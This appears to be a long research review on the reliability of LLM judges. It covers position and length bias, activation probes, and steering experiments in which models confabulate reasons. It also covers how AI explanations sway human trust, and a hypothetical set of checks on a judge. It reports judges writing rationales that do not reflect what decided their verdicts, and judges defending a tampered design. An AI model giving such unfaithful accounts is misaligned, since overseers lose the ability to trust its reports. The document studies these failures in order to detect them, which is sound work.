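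It is less clear that reasoning weakens the judge's position bias, β. Consistency rose most on the reasoning questions, where accuracy also rose most, and neither changed much in ordinary chat. Zhang and colleagues' model, described earlier, would predict this even if β stayed the same. A judge that works out that one answer contains a mistake has a stronger preference, θ, so the same bias flips fewer of its verdicts. Jayarao and colleagues report no repeated runs in the same order, so an unknown share of the flips in both modes is due to chance. With thinking, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained about 19 points of accuracy on both ordinary chat and the reasoning questions, but hardly any on hard chat and safety, where it stayed below 50%.

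Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern on hard pairs, which they built from six answers by one model. GPT-OSS-120B judged more consistently as its reasoning effort went from low to high, though they call the improvement minor. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was inconsistent on 39.6% of the hard pairs, compared with 46.7% for its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The gap was largest in mathematics (27.6% against 49.0%) and almost disappeared on questions about following precise instructions (45.1% against 45.5%). The two models differ in more than their reasoning, but the pattern again suggests that reasoning helps most on questions that require working something out. In *Tampered ML*, too, accuracy in both orders rose with reasoning effort.

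Writing more before the verdict does not always make a model judge more consistent. Feng and colleagues also had one model run several agents, cast as a critic, a psychologist and a scientist, that debated each pair before deciding. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, inconsistency on the hard pairs rose from 38.6% to 65.1%. A larger Qwen3 model became more consistent on the hard pairs but less consistent on the easy ones.

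### Why leaving the reasons out can look better

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked GPT-4o and three smaller judges for a verdict, either alone or after a brief explanation. Most studies record only the letter of the verdict, but they recorded the probability each judge gave to every possible verdict. They measured position bias as the difference between an answer's probability when it is shown first and when it is shown second.

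When GPT-4o chose between two answers, the average difference was 0.086 with an explanation and 0.087 without. But the average of the squared differences, which gives large differences more weight, was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without.

Two imaginary judges, each given 100 pairs, show how this can happen. The first reverses completely on 9 pairs, from certain of one answer to certain of the other, and doesn't change on the rest. The second shifts by 0.3 on 30 pairs. Both have an average difference of 0.09, but the average squared difference is 0.09 for the first and 0.027 for the second. GPT-4o with an explanation resembles the first judge, since nearly all of its position bias comes from complete reversals. Without an explanation, it has about as much bias in total, but spread over smaller shifts.

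An explanation makes the verdict that follows it almost certain. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities on a scale where an even split between two letters would score 0.5. On RewardBench, the average was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. They attribute the drop to the model committing itself to one line of reasoning among several it could have written. In symbols, with x for the prompt and r for a possible rationale:

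P(wax | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(wax | x, r)

The left side is the judge's overall chance of choosing the wax answer, averaged over all the rationales it might write and weighted by how likely each one is. Wang and colleagues generated one rationale per request, always taking the most probable token, so they measured P(wax | x, r) for a single r. If other rationales would have favoured the hinge answer, the near-certainty after this one overstates how firmly the judge prefers wax. Averaging the probabilities over many sampled rationales would give a fairer comparison with the judge that writes none.

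Leaving out the explanation therefore mainly helps people who use the probabilities. Someone who reads only the letter sees the same flip whether the probability of wax falls from 60% to 40% or from 100% to 0. When Wang and colleagues scored GPT-4o by its letters alone, removing the explanation raised its accuracy from 88.4% to 89.7% on RewardBench and lowered it from 86.3% to 85.6% on MT-Bench. The smaller judges compared pairs less accurately without the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.9% to 58.9% on RewardBench and from 76.2% to 63.0% on MT-Bench.

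The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Jayarao and colleagues counted changed letters in small models that think before answering, while Wang and colleagues measured probabilities after a brief explanation. Where the studies overlap, on small judges comparing pairs, both found that reasoning improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o ranked a whole list of answers, the answers' positions affected its ranking less if it first wrote out the pairwise comparisons than if it wrote the list directly, although the direct lists were more accurate. On this evidence, reasoning seems to help when it uncovers a real difference between the answers, but otherwise it may turn a slight preference into a confident verdict.

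Wang and colleagues also suggest having a verdict-first judge write several rationales, each following a different verdict. A reader would then see the case for both answers and the probability that the judge would choose each.

### The verdict after the prose

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) measured how probable a judge's verdict token was after the judge had written its reasoning. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, fact-checked claims against evidence and answered "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". Across 279 replies, the median probability of the verdict it gave was 1.000, and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of those replies, the judge took one side although the dataset labelled the evidence as conflicting, and "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the judge had already committed to a verdict in its reasoning, and that the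 verdict token "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it".

The verdict was therefore settled by the end of the reasoning, but this doesn't show when. The last token would be almost certain whether the verdict was settled during the writing or was already settled and the prose was written to justify it. A person who read the finished prose could predict the verdict in either case.

Reasons written first do not always determine the verdict either. In another of Xu's tests, judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before deciding. GPT-5.6 Terra took one side on 27 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting, and for 18 of them its own list contained evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. These cases may not all be mistakes, since a judge can reasonably overrule a weak objection, and Xu did not have people confirm that the evidence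 really conflicted. The evidence-first protocol of Tapwal and colleagues avoids a mismatch between evidence and verdict by adding up scores to produce the verdict.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

Researchers examine a model's activations to find out what it has computed before it writes. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to a long list of numbers and passes it to the next. Those numbers are the activations, and the running total is called the residual stream. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known outcomes, then check whether the score predicts the outcome on new examples.

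Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, applied this to five small models, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they read the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything. The probe's weights were the average activations before a "yes" minus the average before a "no":

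w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question scored high if its activations pointed in the direction of w. The answer options were in random order, so the probe could not succeed by predicting the letter A or B.

The usual measure of such a probe is the AUC, which here is the chance that the probe scores a question the model goes on to answer "yes" higher than one it goes on to answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table averages the results over the five models and also shows how much written reasoning improved their accuracy.

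| Question | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

For the first two kinds of question, the final answer was almost completely predictable at the colon, and reasoning added almost nothing to accuracy. Cox and colleagues observe that the probes were weaker where reasoning was more useful, as one would expect if the model works out those answers while writing. But the match is loose, since reasoning helped almost as much on sport as on logic, yet the sport answers were far more predictable. On logic, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and also had the most predictable answers of any model.

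Even when a probe can predict a model's answer before the model writes its reasoning, an argument can still change that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed their own reasoning. But when the researchers inserted a misleading argument instead, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

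Cox and colleagues think the probe detects general concepts that make a certain answer likely, such as "impossible" or "implausible", rather than a decision. Likewise, a probe that predicted a judge's preference for the wax answer might be detecting how good each answer is, before the judge has compared them.

### Pushing the answer and watching the argument

A probe can only predict. To see whether the direction it found affects the answer, Cox and colleagues edited the activations while the model was writing:

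new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes the model's answer toward "yes", and a negative α pushes it toward "no". In one example, the question was whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without the edit, the model gave a true premise and the correct answer. With a push toward "yes", it gave the wrong answer and justified it by writing that Messi is a basketball player.

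Any large disturbance can make a model answer at random, which on yes-or-no questions would change about half of its answers. Cox and colleagues therefore also pushed by the same amount in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w changed more answers, especially in the larger models.

GPT-5-mini then sorted the arguments behind the changed answers. Some were confabulations, which supported the new answer with a made-up fact. In others, the facts were correct but the answer didn't follow from them. As the pushes got stronger, a growing share of the arguments had both faults and were incoherent.

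The confabulations look like post-hoc reasoning, but the edit applied to every token the model wrote, so it could have produced the false statement about Messi first, and that statement could then have led to the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues reply that this can't explain the arguments whose facts stayed correct while the answer changed. But the edit also applied to the tokens of the final answer, so in those cases it may have changed the answer directly. Neither kind of case rules out both alternatives. Cox and colleagues point out that stopping the edit just before the final answer would help.

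The one test on a reasoning model was less successful. Probes could predict some of the model's answers in advance, but steering its activations seldom changed them. The evidence for early commitment is therefore strongest for small models on easy questions, where long reasoning adds little.

### Predicting which verdicts will flip

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, used probes on judges comparing two answers. They wanted to predict, from a judgment in one order, whether the judge would change its preference if the answers were swapped. Four small judges compared 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that supplies a reference verdict for each pair. Each judge wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and then its verdict.

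For comparison, Shaik and colleagues built a second predictor without using the activations. It combined the stated confidence, the model's relative preference for the two verdict letters, the difference in the answers' lengths, and which answer had won. They also tested the probe on 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons without retraining it. The last three columns of the table give AUCs.

| Judge | Pairs flipped on JudgeBench | Other predictor | Probe | Probe on MT-Bench |
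|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The probe beat the other predictor for every judge, so the activations contain information about a coming flip beyond what can be inferred from the stated confidence and the final letter. For Llama 3.1 8B, the signal was weak, and the other predictor performed close to chance.

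Shaik and colleagues read the activations immediately before the verdict token, after the brief reasoning was complete, so these results don't show that the verdict was settled before the reasons were written. The probe could have drawn on anything the judge had just written, including signs of difficulty in choosing. Running the same probe at the end of the prompt and again after each sentence of the reasoning would show when the flip became predictable.

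It is also unclear whether the probe detects sensitivity to position in particular. Random sampling did not cause the flips, because the judges always took the most probable token. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order within each pair changed between 19 and 47. But when a judge gives both verdicts nearly equal probability, any small change to the prompt might reverse its choice, and the probe may be detecting these near-ties. Rewording an irrelevant part of the prompt would test this. If the same pairs flipped, the probe would be detecting close choices, which many changes besides order can reverse.

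### Preferences that the verdict misses

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) examines whether a judge's activations contain the information needed for the right verdict even when it gives the wrong one. The test used the hard part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 open-weight judges agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of the pairs, even after averaging over both answer orders. A probe trained on the same judges' activations agreed on 84.6%.

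The comparison favours the probe, because it learned from human labels for this benchmark and the judges did not. It could have learned that the longer answer is usually worse here, since always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length, position and other surface features before training the probe. It still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. This 18-point margin is better evidence that the activations contain information about quality than the original 39-point gap is.

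The advantage also depends on the benchmark. Across eight collections of pairs, a simpler version of the probe beat the order-averaged verdicts by 7 points on average, but most of that gain came from LLMBar and one other collection where length strongly predicted the labels. On JudgeBench the probe was slightly worse than the averaged verdicts. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, reading the activations did not improve the results.

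Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited activations in 41 judges. In one kind of edit, they copied activations from a run on a changed prompt into the original run. This first reversed the verdict about 58% of the way through the layers, but they couldn't read the verdict directly until about 91%. "Early" here means in the early layers at the point where the judge decides, not before the judge has written its reasons.

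Other edits located some of the judges' biases. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. Switching off the heads most responsible for position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%. Length bias followed a single direction in the activations, much like Cox and colleagues' w, and removing that direction changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11. The judges did not agree with people more often afterwards, so removing a bias did not make them use the better information the probe had found.

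### What the judge used

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse. Information is decodable if a probe can extract it from the activations. It has causal influence if editing it changes the verdict. The judge used it if it contributed to the verdict the judge gave without any edit. They establish the first two claims but do not settle the third.

The distinction matters because a model can contain information that it doesn't use in a given decision. A probe might find that the hinge answer is better even though the judge picks the wax answer because it came first. A strong enough edit, in turn, can change a verdict through a process the judge wouldn't normally use. Across judges, how early an edit could reverse the verdict was also almost unrelated to how much the probe improved on the verdict, with a correlation of 0.06.

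Cox and colleagues have evidence for the first two claims on yes-or-no questions, and Shaik and colleagues have evidence for the first on position flips. None of the three studies shows that a judge comparing two answers chooses one because of its position and then writes reasons to fit that choice.

An experiment on the door advice could come closer. It would use a judge that writes its reasons before its verdict and picks whichever answer is listed first. The experimenter would switch off the heads that carry position bias while the judge read the prompt, then restore them before it began to write. If the judge now preferred the same answer in both orders, position information picked up before writing would have contributed to the original flip. Comparing the rationales with and without the edit would show whether the reasons had changed along with the verdict. As controls, the experimenter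 would switch off random heads in one run and, in another, switch off the position-bias heads only after the judge had begun to write.

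## Why a reader cannot tell from the text

Someone reading a judge's rationale usually has the question, the two answers, the verdict and the reasons, and has to decide from these whether the reasons explain the verdict. The reader can rarely switch off parts of the judge to see what changes.

### True points for either answer

Suppose two answers differ in five respects that a judge might mention, and each difference is independently as likely to favour one answer as the other. All five will favour the same answer only 1 time in 16 (2 × 1/2⁵). The other 15 times, the judge can make at least one true point for whichever answer it has picked. Real differences are not random in this way, and a much better answer will win on most of them. But some criteria come in opposed pairs, which guarantee a point for each answer. If one answer is longer, a judge can praise it for depth or the other for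 brevity. Both verdicts are defensible unless the prompt fixes how much each criterion counts.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how convincing a model's arguments are when it is told which side to argue. For each of 100 commonsense questions, they had GPT-4o argue for and against a correct answer, and for and against a wrong one. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued for this answer by saying that bedrooms are private and quiet, and against it by saying that many people share theirs.

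People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 to 5. On questions about social situations, wrong answers averaged 2.81 with an argument for them and 1.85 with an argument against them. Correct answers averaged 3.84 with an argument for them and 2.72 with one against. GPT-4o was arguing an assigned side, not explaining its own verdict, and the choice of side changed people's ratings by about a point.

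Correct answers received ratings 0.26 to 0.44 points lower with a supporting argument than with no argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people doubt it. But the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so a difference between the two groups of raters could also explain the gap. The comparison between arguments for and against doesn't have this problem.

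A judge can present a fault as a merit. In an example from Ebadian and colleagues, a judge identified "a minor supervision leak" in the tampered design, meaning the experiment gave a model information it should not have had. The judge preferred that design anyway, because the design disclosed the leak.

### What training rewards

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between responses. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite psychological research in which people favoured longer and more detailed explanations, and argue that this preference would shape what models write. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, similarly suspect that training for user satisfaction makes explanations persuasive, but neither study tested this.

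The suggestion is plausible because a rater who compares two rationales sees their wording but not what produced the verdicts. If a slot-driven verdict and a content-driven one come with the same specific, assured rationale, both earn the same reward. Training of this kind can therefore make rationales more specific without making them more faithful.

Researchers have often overlooked the same distinction. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) discusses several studies in which judges wrote explanations, and reports that none examined whether the explanations were faithful. Some checked only that they were coherent or stable, and others did not evaluate them at all.

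### What a specific rationale does to the odds

How much a reader learns from a rationale depends on how much more often that kind of rationale accompanies one kind of verdict than the other. Suppose the slot decides 30% of a judge's verdicts and content decides the rest. The judge gives a specific rationale for 95% of the slot-driven verdicts and 97% of the content-driven ones. If the experimenter swaps the answers, the judge changes its preferred answer in 90% of the slot-driven cases and 10% of the content-driven ones. All these figures are invented. For 1,000 verdicts they give:

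| What the reader knows | Slot-driven verdicts | Content-driven verdicts | Chance that the verdict is slot-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The rationale is specific | 285 | 679 | 29.6% |
| The rationale is vague | 15 | 21 | 42% |
| The verdict flips | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| The verdict does not flip | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |

Seeing a specific rationale leaves the reader almost exactly where they started. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

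odds after = odds before × (rate in slot-driven cases / rate in content-driven cases)

The odds that the judge followed the label start at 3 to 7. The specific rationale multiplies them by 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98, and the flip multiplies them by 0.90/0.10, or 9. A vague rationale would change the odds more than a specific one, but only 36 in 1,000 of this judge's rationales are vague.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes two simple kinds of judge that could produce such flip rates. One picks the answer it prefers with probability p in each order, so its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The other picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, so its verdicts disagree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If p and q are both about 0.95, the flip rate is about 10% for the first judge and 90% for the second.

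A flip is less informative when judges are less extreme. *Who Judges Matters* estimates that one judge, Gemma, followed the first position in about 88% of its choices, which implies a flip rate of 79%. If content-driven verdicts were noisier too, with p at 0.8, they would flip 32% of the time, and a flip would raise the chance of a slot-driven verdict from 30% to only 51%. With the original flip rates but only 5% of verdicts slot-driven, a flip would raise that chance from 5% to 32%. The division into two kinds of verdict is also a simplification, because real judges decide on mixed grounds.

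A skilled reader might notice features other than specificity, but a feature helps only if it appears at clearly different rates in the two kinds of rationale. Raters found no such difference in emotion, detail or certainty between people's justifications for a face they had chosen and for one they had not.

### True reasons that don't help

Arunkumar studied decisions whose causes are known exactly. Twenty language models explained why requests for things such as public housing, food assistance or access to a document had been denied under seven sets of written rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone rules an applicant out. Gemma 4 12B explained that the family's assets were over the limit. That was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be denied again because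 of the home.

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites, but not the request itself, could reverse the decision. When several rules each bar a request, the explanation has to cite at least one fact behind each rule. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% failed this test.

Three models then graded 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows how often each grader gave a 4 or 5 for the correctness of the reasons. It also shows the AUC for how well two of the ratings separated recourse-valid explanations from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

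| Grader | Reasons rated correct | AUC when asked whether the reasons are correct | AUC when asked whether acting on them would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Most of the explanations did name a rule behind the denial, so a high correctness rating was often deserved. But the ratings barely distinguished these explanations from those that didn't name one (AUC 0.54 to 0.56). The graders therefore approved nearly every explanation, whether or not it met the standard they had been given.

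Asking about the outcome worked much better for two of the three graders. It also seems to have improved the overall quality rating that came next in the same prompt. When GPT-6 Luna answered each question in a separate prompt, its AUC on the outcome question stayed about the same, but its AUC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Qwen3.8 27B's weaker result shows that a better question is not enough if the grader can't work out the answer.

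A reader of the door rationale could similarly ask whether the hinge answer would have won if it had mentioned humidity. A careful reader can answer this kind of question about a housing application by applying the written rules. No written rules determine a judge's verdict on two pieces of advice, so the reader would have to add humidity to the hinge answer and run the judge again.

### How explanations affect people

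In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

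Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation, so at least some readers notice when an explanation contradicts itself. The contradictions arose unplanned when the researchers used real AI systems to generate the explanations, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

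Palod and colleagues gave 125 people, in five groups of 25, science and mathematics exam problems that most of them could not solve. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against the answer.

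| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| The chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

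Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't clearly support this. The acceptance rate was 21 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, both among people who saw the chain of thought and among people who saw both sides. Each acceptance rate is also based on only about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

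In the last column, people rated the one-sided arguments highest for showing how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. They gave the lowest ratings to the chain of thought that DeepSeek-R1 wrote on the way to its answer.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who check facts with an AI assistant. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of people working alone was right 71.3%. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. As people gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and help that pushed a conclusion made them less accurate.

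*LLM4Trust* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. We would expect an average gain if most of the explanations were sound, so the result doesn't show how well people cope with an explanation that supports a wrong answer.

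The problem remains when the reader is another model. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested model judges that assess answers about images. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, ordinary plausible explanations changed the judges' decisions about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

### Stated confidence

Judges can also report their confidence in a verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this confidence predicts flips. The judges compared 1,850 pairs in both orders, giving a verdict and a probability for each possible verdict but no reasons. The table shows how many of each judge's flips were on pairs where it had given its verdict a probability of at least 90%. JEV is a commercial service that returns only probabilities, while the other judges wrote theirs in their replies.

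| Judge | Pairs that flipped | Share of flips at 90% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 0% |
| JEV | 95 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 208 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152 | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 187 | 70% |

Accepting only GPT-6 Astra's confident verdicts would have avoided all of its flips, but the same rule would have let through most of the flips by the last three judges. These shares don't give the chance that a confident verdict will flip, because that also depends on how many stable verdicts were confident. That chance is known for JEV, which flipped on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs where its confidence was at least 90%, compared with 46% of the pairs where it was below 60%.

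Stated confidence was less useful in the small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested, which wrote brief reasons before giving their confidence. The flip predictor described earlier included stated confidence, but part of its limited success came from information about which answer had won. When Shaik and colleagues compared only verdicts for the same answer, the predictor's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66. They note that asking for confidence before the verdict may have weakened the signal. The judges in the two studies also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing reasons makes stated confidence less reliable.

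Order can also affect the confidence a model reports. Ebadian and colleagues found that, on pairs where a model picked the original design in both orders, several models, most clearly the Opus models, tended to report lower confidence when the original came second. These models also reasoned at greater length in that order, even on pairs where their confidence stayed the same, so the extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every item, so a reader can learn nothing about any particular verdict from its confidence.

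A stable, confident judge can still be wrong. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether general responses contained false information, without giving it anything to check them against. Its confidence averaged 96%, but it agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Errors a reader can catch

Some rationales contain claims that a reader can disprove by checking the answers. In *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, Urban (2026) asked a small judge model to pick which of five news summaries the model DistilBART had written. The judge was right about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and usually picked a more fluent summary by Llama 3. In one reply, it accurately described DistilBART's style as concise and plain, then attributed those qualities to the Llama 3 summary. A reader with both summaries could see that the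 description didn't fit the Llama 3 one.

A reader can just as easily check claims that something is missing, and about a third of the specific ones in Rastogi's experiment were false. A false claim is a good reason to reject the argument, but it doesn't show that the slot determined the verdict, because a judge that follows content can also misread an answer.

Invented quotations are another exception. If a judge quotes one of the two answers, a text search will show whether the words are there. Quotations from outside the prompt are harder to check. In one of Ebadian and colleagues' examples, a judge misquoted the published paper from memory and defended the tampered design because it matched the false quotation. A reader could not have found the mistake from the two designs alone and would have had to look up the paper.

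## A sequence of checks for one judge

The text of a rationale can't establish what produced the verdict, so checking this requires changing the input and running the judge again. In this hypothetical example, a judge compares 200 pairs of answers. Each prompt names the models that wrote the answers, and the judge has to pick a winner and justify the choice in two sentences. The table lists a sequence of checks, the number of calls (requests to a model) each one adds, and invented results.

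| Check | Calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 200 | A verdict and a rationale for every pair |
| Same order again | 200 | 12 verdicts change |
| Order swapped | 200 | The winner changes in 50 pairs: first slot twice in 41, second slot twice in 9 |
| Two identical answers | 200 | The judge picks the first 138 times |
| Model names exchanged | 200 | 15 verdicts change |
| Answers edited in 60 pairs, four ways | 240 | 14, 11, 41 and 4 verdicts change |
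| Second reader matches rationales to answers | 400 | 150 right with the reasons, 120 without |
| Factual claims checked | 200 | 31 rationales contain a false claim |

The whole sequence takes 1,840 calls. The judge receives 1,240 of them, and another model receives the 600 in the last two rows.

### Repeating, swapping and duplicating

Based on the repeat run, we can attribute 12 changed verdicts to chance. If no verdict had changed, the judge would be reproducible but could still ignore the content of the answers, as a judge that always picks the first answer does.

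The swap changed the winner in 50 pairs and the repeat in 12, and 41 of the swap's 50 changes favoured the first slot. Order therefore decides some of this judge's verdicts, but the counts don't identify which of the 50 would have changed anyway. In the other 150 pairs, order probably did not decide the verdict, but this check doesn't show what did. If there is money for only one check, the swap is the better choice, because a split of 41 to 9 is evidence of an order effect even without a repeat.

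For the third check, the experimenter takes one answer from each pair and submits it twice in the same prompt. A judge with no position preference would pick the first copy about 100 times, and rarely more than 114. A count of 138 shows that the judge favors the first position or its letter when the content is identical. Any rationale that calls one copy more accurate is false, though the prompt forced the judge to choose.

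A clean result on identical answers is only weak evidence that a judge is unbiased. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that could declare a tie did so for every pair of identical answers, in both orders. But order affected the same judges' verdicts when only one answer displayed citations. A judge can recognise identical answers without evaluating them, so this check may miss a bias that appears only when the answers differ.

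Swapping the model names changed 15 of the 200 verdicts, compared with 12 in the repeat. If the swap had changed many more than 12, mostly toward the same name, a rationale that didn't mention the names would have left out a cause of the verdict. The difference of 3 could easily be chance, but with a margin of error of about 10, the names might still determine up to 13 verdicts. Hiding the names removes any influence they have, so experimenters who can hide them should do so even after a reassuring result.

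### A judge that follows length

A judge can pass the swap test and still give an unfaithful rationale. A judge that always picks the longer answer would give the same verdicts when the experimenter repeats the prompt, swaps the order or exchanges the names. It could still write that the winner is more accurate, which might well be true, even though it chose the winner for its length.

Suppose the longer answer won 129 of the imaginary judge's 150 consistent pairs. This suggests that the judge favors length but doesn't prove it, because longer answers are often better. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore compared judges with people on the same pairs. Their twelve judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.2% for the human annotators. In verdicts on overall quality, the gap disappeared when the lengths were similar and grew to 9.1 points when one answer was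 at least twice as long as the other. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of length, since longer answers also differ in content.

Length can also spoil the obvious test of a stated reason. The wax and hinge answers about the sticking door have 32 words each, so adding any sentence about humidity to the hinge answer makes it longer. A judge that favors longer answers would then switch to it. An experimenter who made no other edit would conclude that humidity had mattered, as stated in the rationale.

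The fifth check avoids this mistake by using four edits. Suppose that in 60 of the 150 consistent pairs, the rationale correctly faults the loser for omitting something specific. The experimenter edits each of these pairs in four ways, each in a new conversation:

- Adding the missing point to the loser changes 14 verdicts.
- Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the loser changes 11.
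- Cutting the winner until it is shorter than the loser, but keeping every fact the rationale praised, changes 41.
- Rewording the winner at its original length changes 4.

Adding the missing point did hardly better than adding the irrelevant sentence. A much better result would have made it likely that the omission influenced the verdict. The small difference doesn't show that the judge invented the reason, because the loser may have had other faults too. The third edit is evidence that length decided most of these verdicts, unless the cuts removed something else the judge valued. If length did decide them, a rationale that mentions only the omission leaves out the main cause.

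### Matching the rationale to an answer

For the sixth check, the experimenter replaces the answers' names in each rationale with X and Y, then shows the rationale, the question and both answers to a second reader, who has to decide which answer is X. A rationale such as "X is clearer and more accurate" does little to help the reader decide.

The reader could still do better than chance by assuming that the better or longer answer won. A control shows how much this helps. The reader sees only "X is better than Y" and is right 120 times out of 200, or 60% of the time. With the full rationale, the reader is right 150 times. If k rationales identify their answer with certainty and the reader guesses the rest as well as in the control, then:

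k + 0.6 × (200 − k) = 150

This gives k = 75. The other 125 rationales are too general for the reader to match to a particular answer, so they don't explain the verdict. The 75 specific rationales do describe the winning answer, but a judge that picked by slot could also have written them.

Mikhailov and colleagues used a different mask to test whether the reasons supported the verdict. They removed explicit statements of preference from rationales whose verdicts disagreed with the human label. A program that checks what a text implies still recovered the judge's verdict from 59.0% of these rationales and the human label from 22.5%. The remaining reasons therefore often favoured the judge's choice.

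The final check compares every factual claim in the rationales with the two answers. The 31 rationales with a false claim are unreliable descriptions of the answers, though the claim may still have influenced the verdict. Even when a rationale has no errors, the slot could have decided the verdict. Checking for truth is especially uninformative when all the explanations come from one model. Arunkumar found that, within a single model's explanations of denied requests, correctness ratings separated useful explanations from the rest with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

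The second reader may also repeat the judge's mistakes. When one of the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study got a comparison wrong, another got it wrong too 69% of the time. Choosing a reader from another developer may not help, because judges from different families agreed about as often as judges from the same family. A person should therefore check at least a sample of the claims.

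### Repairing the verdict

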